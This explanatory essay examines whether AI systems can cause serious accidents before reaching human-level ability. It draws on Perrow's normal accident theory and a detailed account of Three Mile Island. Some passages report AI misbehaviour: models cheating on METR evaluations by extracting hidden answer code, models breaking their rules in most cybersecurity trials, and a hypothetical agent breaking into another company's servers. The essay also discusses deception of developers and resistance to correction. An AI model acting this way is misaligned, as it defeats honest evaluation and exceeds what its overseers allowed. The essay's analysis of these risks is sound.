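# AI accidents before human-level intelligence, and how the risk may change after it

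## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, operate web browsers and carry out long jobs on computer networks with little supervision, and some of their failures cause harm. An AI accident is harm that no one intended, arising from how people built, ran or connected a system. Researchers disagree about how bad such accidents can become, especially as systems approach the abilities of a capable person. One position is that complex, interacting AI systems can cause serious accidents well before any of them matches a human across the full range of abilities, and that the risk may rise sharply once systems reach that level.

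### Two claims that can come apart

It helps to give the two halves names: the early-accident claim and the sharp-rise claim. Either can be true without the other.

The early-accident claim and the sharp-rise claim can each be true without the other. Suppose that AI systems of moderate ability run parts of the electricity grid, and that every few years a series of small faults causes a deadly blackout. Engineers learn from each one, the systems make fewer mistakes as they improve, and the death toll stays level or falls. Only the early-accident claim is true in this case. Now suppose instead that weak systems fail all the time, but so clumsily that people catch nearly every failure before it does damage. Then a developer builds a system that can plan years ahead and hide what it is doing, and the first serious accident is enormous. This would make the sharp-rise claim true and the early-accident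 claim false.

Evidence for one part of the claim is not automatically evidence for the other. Even a long list of alarming incidents with today's systems does not show that risk will climb steeply later. To predict that climb from the incidents, one needs a further premise, such as that both have the same causes.

The early-accident claim uses the weak word "can," so one serious accident involving a system clearly less capable than a person is enough to establish it. The sharp-rise claim uses "may," which is weaker still and makes the claim almost impossible to refute, since few people would rule out a sharp rise. The disagreement is over how likely the rise is and how large it would be.

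### Accident, misuse and structural harm

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the usual division of harms from AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse risk is the possibility that people use AI unethically. The clearest cases are those in which they intend harm, such as forging video to cause political disruption. Accident risk is the possibility that a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something.

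Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both categories, accident and misuse, cover only the last step before the harm. Some harm has a structural cause, meaning that competition and incentives push almost anyone in a given position towards the same risky choice. Their historical example is the European railway system before 1914, which worked as designed but had interlocking schedules that demanded fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped to cause a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If better data processing let one state track another's hidden missiles, the second state would have a reason to strike early in a crisis, even though no AI system had malfunctioned or been misused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's rough test is whether the harm would have become much less likely if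 one engineer had been more careful or one user less malicious. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the cause is structural.

Real cases mix the categories. One crash in early 2018, for example, was an accident with a structural cause. A self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The case fits a definition of accidents based on unintended *harm* well, but it fits one based on unintended *behaviour* rather badly because, strictly speaking, the car did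 what its engineers had set it up to do.

In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) instead classifies bad outcomes by who wanted them. In misuse, the people involved wanted the outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it and it came about through error. She doubts these categories help much with specific scenarios, and describes one that fits none of them easily, in which AI gives a group of people what they want at the expense of future or distant resources they do not care about.

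Under the definition at the start of this section, whether an event is an accident depends only on what *people* intended. Misalignment (a system's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intended) is therefore one cause of accidents rather than a separate category. If an AI system breaks into another company's servers to finish its assignment, and nobody asked it to, the break-in is an accident, even if it looks deliberate in the logs.

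Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects that the word "accident" absolves the people who research, develop and deploy the technology. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) He argues that "accident" suggests an unpredictable effect, when the likely cause is an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough. He also objects to "misuse", because almost nobody wants to destroy the world; people are just willing to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. Krueger expects reckless and negligent deployment of any technology whose harms fall heavily on others, unless regulation prevents it.

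Several readers replied that the word "accident" doesn't absolve anyone. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents while blaming Boeing for them, and added that "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had the word in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, noted that road safety specialists are abandoning the term for roughly Krueger's reasons.

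The replies seem right about the word "accident", and Krueger seems right about the two-way split, which was his main target. A developer who ships a product knowing that it will occasionally wreck a customer's files is negligent, even without intending harm. Krueger would not call a known side effect an accident, but the definition used here does, and it leaves the question of blame open. The drawback is that "accident" then covers everything from bad luck to gross recklessness, so a reader has to ask in each case which it was.

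### Risk

In the simplest usage, risk is probability times severity. A fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 million of damage carries a risk of $50,000 a year. So does a fault with a 1 in 10 chance of causing $500,000 of damage, though an insurer would treat the two very differently. Risk can rise even as accidents become rarer. If the probability halves and the severity grows tenfold, the risk is five times what it was. To judge whether newer systems carry less risk, one therefore needs evidence of how severe their failures are as well as how often they occur.

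### Human-level AI

Human-level AI is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as a capable person. This definition covers a fairly wide range of systems because almost every term in it is loose. "Nearly all" might mean nine tasks in ten or 99 in 100, and a capable person might be a typical office worker or a leading specialist. The definition also doesn't specify speed or cost.

Another common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), overlaps with human-level intelligence but can have a different meaning. ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes tests of machine reasoning, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because this definition is about learning, a system that could do most existing jobs would not meet it if it had needed vastly more practice than a person does. A system that could learn any human skill as efficiently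 as a person would meet it, even if it had not yet learned most professions.

"Human-level" can describe a system's ability alone, or it can also include its speed and the number of copies running. The forum post *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* argues that a system of about human ability could be lethal without first making itself smarter, if it took over its servers and ran many fast copies of itself. One reply objects that something equivalent to all of humanity working together with perfect coordination is a superintelligence, not human-level AI, and that the first human-level systems might run fifty times slower than a person. The objection is partly about words, but it identifies a real weakness. If "human-level" includes speed and copying, the claim that risk rises sharply at that point is close to true by definition. If it doesn't, the claim needs a separate argument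 that human-level systems will be fast and numerous.

AI systems are also uneven in their skills, so none is likely to resemble a person when it first counts as human-level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, completed research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a new model, 35% of those that involved launching such training, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users, even though these are closely related jobs in one company. If skills improve at such different rates, the first system to reach human level at its worst important skill will already be far above human level at many others.

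### Whether human level is the right threshold

Some researchers conclude that the threshold of human-level intelligence is a distraction. Krakovna, in *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence*, recommends dropping the word "intelligence" from discussions of catastrophic risk, because people define it differently, associate it with consciousness, or dismiss the danger on the grounds that nobody can define intelligence. She says the worry is about what systems can do. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* goes further and predicts that the first society-scale risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

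Any given kind of harm requires only some of the skills that people have, and a machine need not acquire skills in the order people do. A machine can therefore have every skill a particular harm requires while still lacking many that any adult has. A missing skill is reassuring only if the harm depends on it and no other ability can replace it. Chess programs beat grandmasters by searching enormous numbers of positions, at a time when grandmasters were probably still better at judging a position. Go programs that could beat any professional turned out to have a blind spot that amateurs could exploit, but it had not stopped the programs from winning.

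How far this argument applies depends on which skills a harm requires. A system needs very few to delete a company's database by mistake. To stay out of human control for months, it might need long-range planning, practical sense about people and the ability to recover from surprises, which together may look a lot like general human competence. "Human-level" is a tolerable shorthand for harms of that sort. Still, the argument is a problem for the sharp-rise claim as people usually state it, because if risk depends on particular skills, nothing special need happen at human level. A better version of the claim is that risk rises sharply once systems have some specific ability, such as the ability to do AI research or to foresee and resist correction. On that version, general test scores are weak evidence about when the rise would come.

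### Where systems stood in late 2026

The measurements available in November 2026 point in different directions.

The most favourable comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and then plan. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reported results for GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and manages its memory. With the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, it scored 98.6% at the same setting and 99.9% at a different one. OpenAI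 had already found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's organisers disagreed that a near-perfect score proves this, because closed and predictable puzzles do not capture the open-endedness of the real world. The 36-point gap is perhaps more instructive, because it shows that ability depends on the model, memory and software together, and that an engineer can change it a great deal without changing the model.

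Two months later, a test of professional work gave nearly the opposite result. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, set AI agents long tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report from a Turkish technology site, adds that this was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, that GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%, and that every model scored zero in law. These scores call for some caution, because safety filters that block certain requests lowered both models' scores, and the companies that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in showing that models still have much to learn. The zero in law also seems at odds with the legal-software firm Harvey's praise for Astra's legal work, though that praise appeared in OpenAI's own announcement.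 In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, the models broke at least one of the rules they had been given, so a low score for competence does not mean that a model is harmless.

The third measure is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses to track progress. It is the length of task that a model completes at a fixed success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR originally found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but more recently it has doubled about every four months. The measure can't extend past the longest tasks in the test, and it has other faults. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, which they defined as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. They detected more cheating than in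 any other public model they had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

On 20 November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, while performance on tasks that call for judgement lagged. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

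Naam thinks, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the trend misleads even where it holds. He argues that tests favour tidy work that a program can mark, and that in OpenAI's internal records the length of real research tasks that AI can complete grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This criticism weakens the forecasts more than the claim that systems are improving, since OpenAI's figures show success on tasks of four to eight hours rising from 13% in March to 35% in October.

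Most of these tests predate the newest models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. OpenAI claims modest gains over GPT-6 Astra on professional work. On the evidence so far, the best systems are within the human band for some kinds of work, above it for others and well below it for jobs that demand sustained judgement. They do not yet meet the "nearly all" requirement in the earlier definition of human-level.

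### What "rise sharply" could mean

People who argue about a sharp rise often have different things in mind, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let *c* stand for capability, treated for simplicity as a single number (which, given the unevenness just described, it is not). Let *R* be the risk that systems of that capability pose, and *t* time. If risk changes smoothly, then

d*R*/d*t* = (d*R*/d*c*) × (d*c*/d*t*)

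The rate at which risk grows equals the extra risk from each added unit of capability, multiplied by the rate at which developers add capability.

One meaning of a sharp rise is that the slope d*R*/d*c* gets steeper around human level, so that each further improvement adds more risk than the last one did. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* treats it as generally agreed that misalignment risk grows with capability. This means that the slope is positive, but leaves open whether it gets steeper.

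People may also mean a threshold beyond which a new kind of harm becomes possible. For example, a system cannot strategically deceive its developers until it reaches some level of skill, and even then the probability of such an accident may be tiny at first. Total risk can therefore keep rising gradually even as the kinds of harm that contribute to it change. This version of the claim is the hardest to test in advance, because there are no past cases from which to estimate how often the new harm will occur.

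Or they may mean a sudden jump in time, with risk climbing in months instead of decades. This can happen even if each gain in capability adds the same amount of risk as before. If each unit of capability adds two units of risk, and developers go from gaining one unit a year to gaining six, risk goes from growing by two units a year to growing by twelve. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years. That is evidence about d*c*/d*t*, the rate at which capability grows, but not about how much risk each improvement adds. Someone who accepts the estimate can still deny that risk per unit of capability rises or that any new kind of harm appears at human level.

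## Why complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents

The early-accident claim draws on an idea from the study of industrial disasters, that some systems have serious accidents because of how their parts fit together. On this view, better parts and more careful staff will reduce those accidents but not end them. The best-known version of the idea is in the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), published five years after a reactor partially melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

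### Component failures and system accidents

In many accidents, one part breaks and an engineer could have predicted the sequence of events that follows. Perrow calls these component failure accidents. For example, the cargo doors of the DC-10 airliner blew open three times, and the third time a fully loaded plane crashed, killing everyone aboard. In a system accident, several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw, and the people in charge cannot understand what is happening in time to stop it. Perrow also calls this a "normal accident" because it arises from the ordinary character of the system, not because it happens often.

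In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow observes that owners have good reason to blame an accident on a failed part, because they can replace the part and describe the system as safer than before. Two months after the accident, Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed one faulty valve and operators who had not followed procedure. Owners who blame the system as a whole have to admit that something similar will happen again.

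### Complexity and coupling

Perrow thought two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. An assembly line has little of it, because when one station stops, the stations after it run out of work and everyone can see why. A chemical plant has far more. For example, one pipe might cool one tank and warm another, so a single blockage would look like two unrelated faults.

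A tightly coupled system has no slack, so a failure in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their water supply, whereas Perrow gives 15 minutes for one rival design and 30 for another. The same fault is much less dangerous if the crew has half an hour to find it.

A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both, as a chart in Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* illustrates. The last column of this table adds the management style he thought each combination required.

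| Interactions | Coupling | Example | Management required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Loose | Most manufacturing | Central or local |
| Simple | Tight | Dam | Central |
| Complex | Loose | University | Local |
| Complex | Tight | Nuclear plant | Central and local at once |

Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time to deliberate and one person's improvisation quickly affects everyone else. Staff have to be drilled in responses that someone worked out beforehand. But in a complex system, trouble can arise that nobody at the centre foresaw, so the people closest to it must be free to investigate, try things and depart from the manual. A nuclear plant needs both central control and local discretion. Perrow doubted that any organisation could train people to obey without question and to think for themselves in the same emergency, so he did not expect better management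 to solve the problem.

### Three Mile Island, step by step

Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The probable cause was water that had leaked through a faulty valve into the air lines that operated other valves, as it had at least twice before. Without the pumps, the generators would soon be unable to carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine shut down within two seconds. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to reduce it, and after eight seconds control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. So far the plant had worked as designed. But the fuel still gave off about 6% of its earlier heat through radioactive decay, and the cooling system had to remove it.

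Emergency pumps started automatically, but no water got through because a valve on each of the two lines was shut, possibly since a test two days earlier. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were shut, but a maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to find the closed valves. Investigators later concluded that the delay added little to the damage, though it distracted the operators while they were trying to understand a worse problem.

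The problem was the relief valve, which should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open. The light on the control panel depended on the electrical signal to the valve, not on the valve's position, so the operators believed the valve had shut. It stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of what the system held.

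The plant had no gauge showing the water level in the core, though one would have revealed the leak. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. The operators judged the amount of water from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. That morning the level rose while the pressure fell, a combination that the plant's superintendent of technical support later said he had never seen. Water in the reactor was turning to steam and pushing the remaining water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose even as the core emptied.

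The operators' training had warned them against letting the pressurizer fill completely, because they would lose easy control of the pressure and might damage the equipment. Two minutes into the accident, other emergency pumps had begun to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators switched one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. This left the core without enough water, though it would have been sensible if the system had been too full, as they believed.

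The crew had other evidence of the leak, but each piece had an innocent explanation. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, as it usually was, because a valve had been leaking slightly for weeks. A sudden spike in pressure looked like a faulty instrument, and some instruments were faulty. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and at one point the computer's printout was an hour and a half behind. A supervisor whose testimony Perrow quotes said that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about". People tend to explain a strange situation with the faults they have practised for, and this crew had practised for accidents with one main cause.

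After about an hour the main coolant pumps began to shake, because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators turned the pumps off to protect them, and the top of the core became uncovered and overheated. At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, but the crew didn't restart the emergency injection for nearly another hour. By then as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water, and part of the core melted. The plant released little radiation. The NRC estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average dose of about one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

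No single fault on this list would have destroyed the reactor. The stuck valve would have been a nuisance if its light had shown its true position, and the misleading pressurizer reading would have mattered less with a gauge in the core. Eight days after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six human, design and mechanical failures. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island said the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but that blaming "operator error" misses the fundamental causes. Perrow, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), went further and said the system caused the accident, not the operators.

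*Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) disputes Perrow's favourite example, tracing major accidents to failures of management rather than to technology. Several facts support this view. The control room never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, and nobody systematically checked the valves when shifts changed. The same kind of valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They avoided a serious accident because the plant was running at about 9% of capacity. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo proposing that the company warn its other customers, but the memo was still circulating within the company when Three Mile Island melted down.

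Perrow replies that warnings stand out only after an accident. American utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody had a workable way to analyse them. The memo stalled because some of the company's experts feared that following its advice would overfill the pressurizer. After the accident the company sent out the new instructions, but within months they proved dangerous at another plant, and the company revised them back towards the old ones. This is a good answer to the charge that the memo contained an obvious fix, though it does less to excuse the 52 alarms.

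### How interactions multiply

Perrow's argument about complexity has a simple arithmetical core. In a system of *n* parts, each part can pair with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

No training programme can rehearse every combination of parts that might be involved in an accident, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, while 1,000 parts form 499,500. Accidents can also involve more than two parts at once, and 1,000 parts form over 166 million groups of three. One Three Mile Island operator estimated that the plant had one or two thousand valves alone, and staff expected to sometimes find one or two of them in the wrong position for no good reason.

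These are counts of possible interactions, and most pairs of parts in a real plant never affect each other. The formula gives an upper limit, and designers have a lot of influence over how close a system comes to it. Suppose they divide 1,000 parts into 20 sealed modules of 50, and each pair of modules can interact only through a single connection. There are then 24,500 possible interactions inside the modules and 190 between them, together about 5% of the original total. Perrow's *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) recommends modular design because a failure in one module is less likely to spread to the rest.

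The same arithmetic helps explain why safety devices can backfire. Adding one to a system of 1,000 parts creates 1,000 new possible pairs. Usually none of them matters, but *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an exception at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, which partly melted the core. At Three Mile Island, staff did not trust a backup cooling system because it might leak, so they vented radioactive gas in a way that released some of it outside.

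Backups also help less than expected when one cause can disable several of them. If two devices each fail once in 100 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of something that disables both, such as a mechanic's repeated mistake, the pair will fail roughly eleven times as often. A Lockheed L-1011 airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. Backups can make people bolder, too. On the space shuttle *Challenger*, a seal and its backup both failed. Dulac and colleagues say that NASA launched the shuttle in cold weather partly because managers trusted the second seal to hold if the first one failed.

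This doesn't show that safety devices do more harm than good on average. Dulac and colleagues think that Perrow's case against redundancy is strong, but that he was wrong to treat redundancy as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or use plugs that fit only the correct socket. Some precautions, such as lifeboats, work even if nobody predicted the cause of the accident.

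### Organisations with good records

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to avoid disasters, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their work suggested that culture and training could make hazardous technology safe enough. Perrow, who studied disasters, denied this for the most complex and tightly coupled systems.

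*Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019), by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, summarises later work on what these organisations have in common. They study near misses as closely as accidents, and treat a long period without incidents as a sign that they have stopped looking hard enough. They bring in people with different expertise so that someone will propose a second interpretation of a strange event, and they let anyone halt operations. Three Mile Island offers some support for seeking a second interpretation. By one account, the leak ended because a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the backup valve. But one of the operators also testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do.

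The Berkeley researchers also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, yet the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. Dulac and colleagues point out that this discretion is very limited, since the sailor can only abort, and the rules for doing so are simple. They argue that wider discretion can be dangerous, citing the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable each made decisions without knowing how these would combine with the others' decisions.

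Dulac and colleagues also object, more seriously, that the Berkeley group studied the wrong systems. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors with strict rules for handing planes over, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay flights in bad weather. The Berkeley researchers themselves described organisations with nearly complete technical knowledge of what they were doing, which by definition rules out much interactive complexity. Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the space shuttle, which had just over 4,000 components in the most critical category and flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems.

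If they are right, the good safety records of aircraft carriers and air traffic control are consistent with Perrow's theory. This reply is weaker for the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, because Perrow's own chart puts nuclear plants among the most complex and tightly coupled systems. Air traffic control also shows that coupling is partly a choice. Perrow accepted that better organisation and technology had reduced both complexity and coupling there, so a system in his most dangerous category today need not stay in it.

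The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. He chose it as a hard test of Perrow's theory, because no accident had ever set off a nuclear weapon and the armed forces had the money, discipline and motive to be careful. Sagan still found a long series of close calls. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

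Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better than high-reliability theory did. He also found that the services learned less from their close calls than high-reliability theory would suggest, partly because people had reason to hide or play down their mistakes. A defender of that theory can answer that every one of these incidents stopped short of catastrophe, as it should in a reliable organisation. The close calls are strong evidence that small failures combine in unforeseen ways even in careful organisations, but much weaker evidence that one of them would eventually have started a war.

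### Reliability and safety

*Beyond Normal Accidents*, by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two co-authors, argues that both theories confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety is a property of the whole system, so one can't tell whether a plant is safe by examining a single valve. High-reliability researchers treat reliability and safety as equivalent, and Perrow seems to assume that an accident begins with something failing.

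The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, crashed because its designers had not considered how its legs and software would affect each other. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced a false signal that the software treated as touchdown, so it shut off the engines. The legs worked properly, and the software did what its specification required. A spare set of legs or a second copy of the program would not have prevented the crash.

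Reliability and safety can also conflict. At Three Mile Island, the operators reliably followed their training, which made the plant less safe. In other emergencies, operators have prevented accidents by breaking the rules.

This criticism corrects Perrow's theory more than it refutes it. If working parts can combine to cause an accident, there are more dangerous interactions than he supposed. The definition of a system accident then has to count a mismatch between two working parts as one of its "small failures", which is particularly important for software. The criticism does weaken the case for his pessimism, because engineers can look for mismatches between specifications before anything breaks. They won't find every one, but they can rule out whole classes of accident.

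### What "inevitable" can mean

Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable is harder to assess. Suppose that a system has the same small chance *p* of a serious accident every year. The chance of at least one accident in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*

This approaches certainty as *T* grows, for any *p* above zero. A system with a 1-in-10 chance of an accident each year has about a 65% chance of one within a decade. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the figure is about 0.001%. An accident is "inevitable" in both systems if they run for ever, but only the first system's risk is worth worrying about. Calling an accident inevitable without giving a rate doesn't distinguish between the two, and no accident-free period can disprove the claim. Dulac and colleagues make a similar complaint about the Berkeley researchers, who counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could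 have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any hazardous organisation still operating would meet that test. Dulac and colleagues would rather compare accidents per unit of activity over a common period, and say that carrier landings are fairly dangerous by this measure.

Perrow sometimes made numerical predictions. In his 1981 article he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the short history of American nuclear power and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. In 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But he later wrote that neither Chernobyl nor the Fukushima disaster of 2011 was a normal accident, the kind his theory predicts, because the people in charge had not tried hard to be safe.

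That classification is itself a problem. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a review of the book's new edition, counts Bhopal, Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill among the disasters that supported the theory, but Perrow's 2012 essay attributes all three to management. By then he used the term "normal accident" only for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe". Three Mile Island is a doubtful fit, since his own article reports that the plant had taken three emergency pumps out of service in violation of federal rules. Very few accidents will qualify if any sign of negligence rules them out.

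The theory is easier to test as a comparison between systems. Among systems whose operators take similar care, those with more complex interactions and tighter coupling should have more accidents in which several minor faults combine, and loosening the coupling should reduce the number. Accident rates per hour of operation could disprove this. The theory also predicts that during such an accident the signals will be ambiguous and the crew will have settled on the wrong explanation.

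A system's position on Perrow's chart does not predict when an accident will happen, because it does not show how often small faults occur or how many of the possible interactions are dangerous. It also does not predict how much harm an accident will do. That depends on what the system contains or controls, which Perrow treated separately, and on what stops the damage from spreading. A university is complex enough to go wrong in many surprising ways, but it contains nothing as dangerous as a reactor core. At Three Mile Island, much of the core was ruined, but the building around it kept nearly all the radiation in.

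## Why an AI accident does not require human-level ability

Neither the relief valve at Three Mile Island nor the light that misled the operators about it had any intelligence. If Perrow was even roughly right, a system can have a serious accident however simple its parts are. Several researchers have extended his theory to AI. *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (Matthijs Maas, 2018) argues that even narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) often operates in opaque, tightly coupled networks where errors spread quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) argues that it is only a matter of time before AI produces a normal accident.

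The argument has four premises:

1. AI parts make a system more opaque and create interactions that nobody planned.
2. People put these parts into processes with little slack.
3. The harm depends on what the system controls, not on how intelligent it is.
4. Such systems run for long enough, and in enough places, for rare combinations of faults to occur.

If all four are true, AI systems well below human level will sometimes cause serious accidents, and better models alone will not end them.

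A shorter argument does not rely on Perrow. *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* (Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2021) sorts AI failures into three kinds. A system may misbehave in unusual conditions (a failure of robustness), pursue a goal that its designers stated badly (specification), or run in a way that people cannot properly monitor or control (assurance). One model can fail in any of these ways by itself, and if it controls something valuable, one failure may be enough to cause an accident. This argument weakens as models become more reliable, whereas the four-premise argument is supposed to hold even then.

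### Opaque parts

Bianchi and colleagues illustrate the first premise with machine translation. Older programs worked in stages, such as labelling the parts of speech and then looking up words, and engineers could check the output of each stage before it reached the next. A modern system translates with a single neural network and has no such checkpoints. They also point to the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

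Parameters are not parts in Perrow's sense, however. A system with five separate stages has ten pairs of stages that could interact, and merging the stages into one network removes all ten. A network with one input and one output looks rather like the sealed modules that Perrow recommended. Its insides may be obscure, but doctors also prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

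This is a good reply to the parameter count, but it doesn't refute the premise. Engineers find dangerous mismatches between parts by comparing specifications, and nobody can fully specify what a trained network will do with every input. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes image classifiers that score well on test pictures but mislabel one after a single pixel changes. An engineer who connects such a classifier to a car's brakes can't list the pictures it will mislabel. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend that designers rate a system's "knowledge gap", which is roughly how much of the system nobody yet understands.

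An early example involves very little intelligence. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers began to use adaptive controllers, which keep re-estimating how a machine behaves and adjust themselves to match. While the machine ran steadily, the controller received too little information to make good estimates, so the estimates slowly drifted until the machine began to oscillate violently. The oscillation provided enough information to correct the estimates, and the machine settled down again. This effect, called bursting, would have baffled operators who didn't know about it. It appeared only when the controller was running real equipment.

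The premise is therefore easier to defend if it claims only that AI parts make it harder to predict which interactions are dangerous. Whether the parts also add interactions depends on how people connect them.

### How much slack there is

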